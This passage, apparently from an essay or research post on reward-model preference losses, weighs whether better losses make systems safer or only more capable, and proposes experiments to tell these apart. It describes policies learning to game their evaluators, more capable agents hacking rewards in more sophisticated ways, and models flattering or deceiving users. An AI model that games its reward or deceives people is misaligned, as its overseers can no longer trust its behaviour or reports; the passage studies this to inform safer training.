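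A better loss could also influence which goals a policy acquires. Wang and colleagues' survey suggests that learning to exploit small errors teaches a policy to treat its evaluator as something to game. If so, a reward with fewer errors would give the policy fewer chances to learn this. The argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that errors from the preference loss can have this effect, and not only errors from faulty tests or careless annotators. Researchers could test this by training policies on reward models that differ only in their loss, then looking for misbehaviour on unrelated tasks.

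### When better rewards make systems more capable

A better reward also makes a system more useful, which can add to the risk. OpenAI says that better and more comprehensive reward signals produce better models for ChatGPT, which is why it keeps experimenting with new ones. People give a more useful system harder jobs and more freedom. Suppose a new loss prevents 20% of harmful failures, but the improved system takes on work where each failure does 50% more harm. Expected harm then rises by 20%.

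More capable policies are also better at finding errors in their rewards. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which reward hacking became more likely as agents became more capable, and Rogero concludes from recent evidence that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways. Any gain in accuracy from a new loss has to keep up with this growing ability to find errors.

A defender can reply that a preference loss probably doesn't drive the most dangerous abilities. Skill at hacking computers or designing experiments probably depends more on pretraining and on tasks with automatic checks. Rewards fitted to comparisons mostly shape how a system treats its users, so improving them should help safety more than it helps those abilities. This seems right for chatbots but is less certain for agents, whose developers may use comparisons to judge long pieces of work that no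 program can score.

A developer can separate the two effects by comparing policies that are equally useful. If policies trained with a new loss flatter or deceive people less often than equally useful ones trained with the log loss, the new loss has made the system safer at that level of usefulness. Greater usefulness alone would not show that the system is safer. Hong and colleagues reported robots' returns and language models' win rates, which both measure usefulness, so we can't tell from their experiments whether a system became safer or only more capable.
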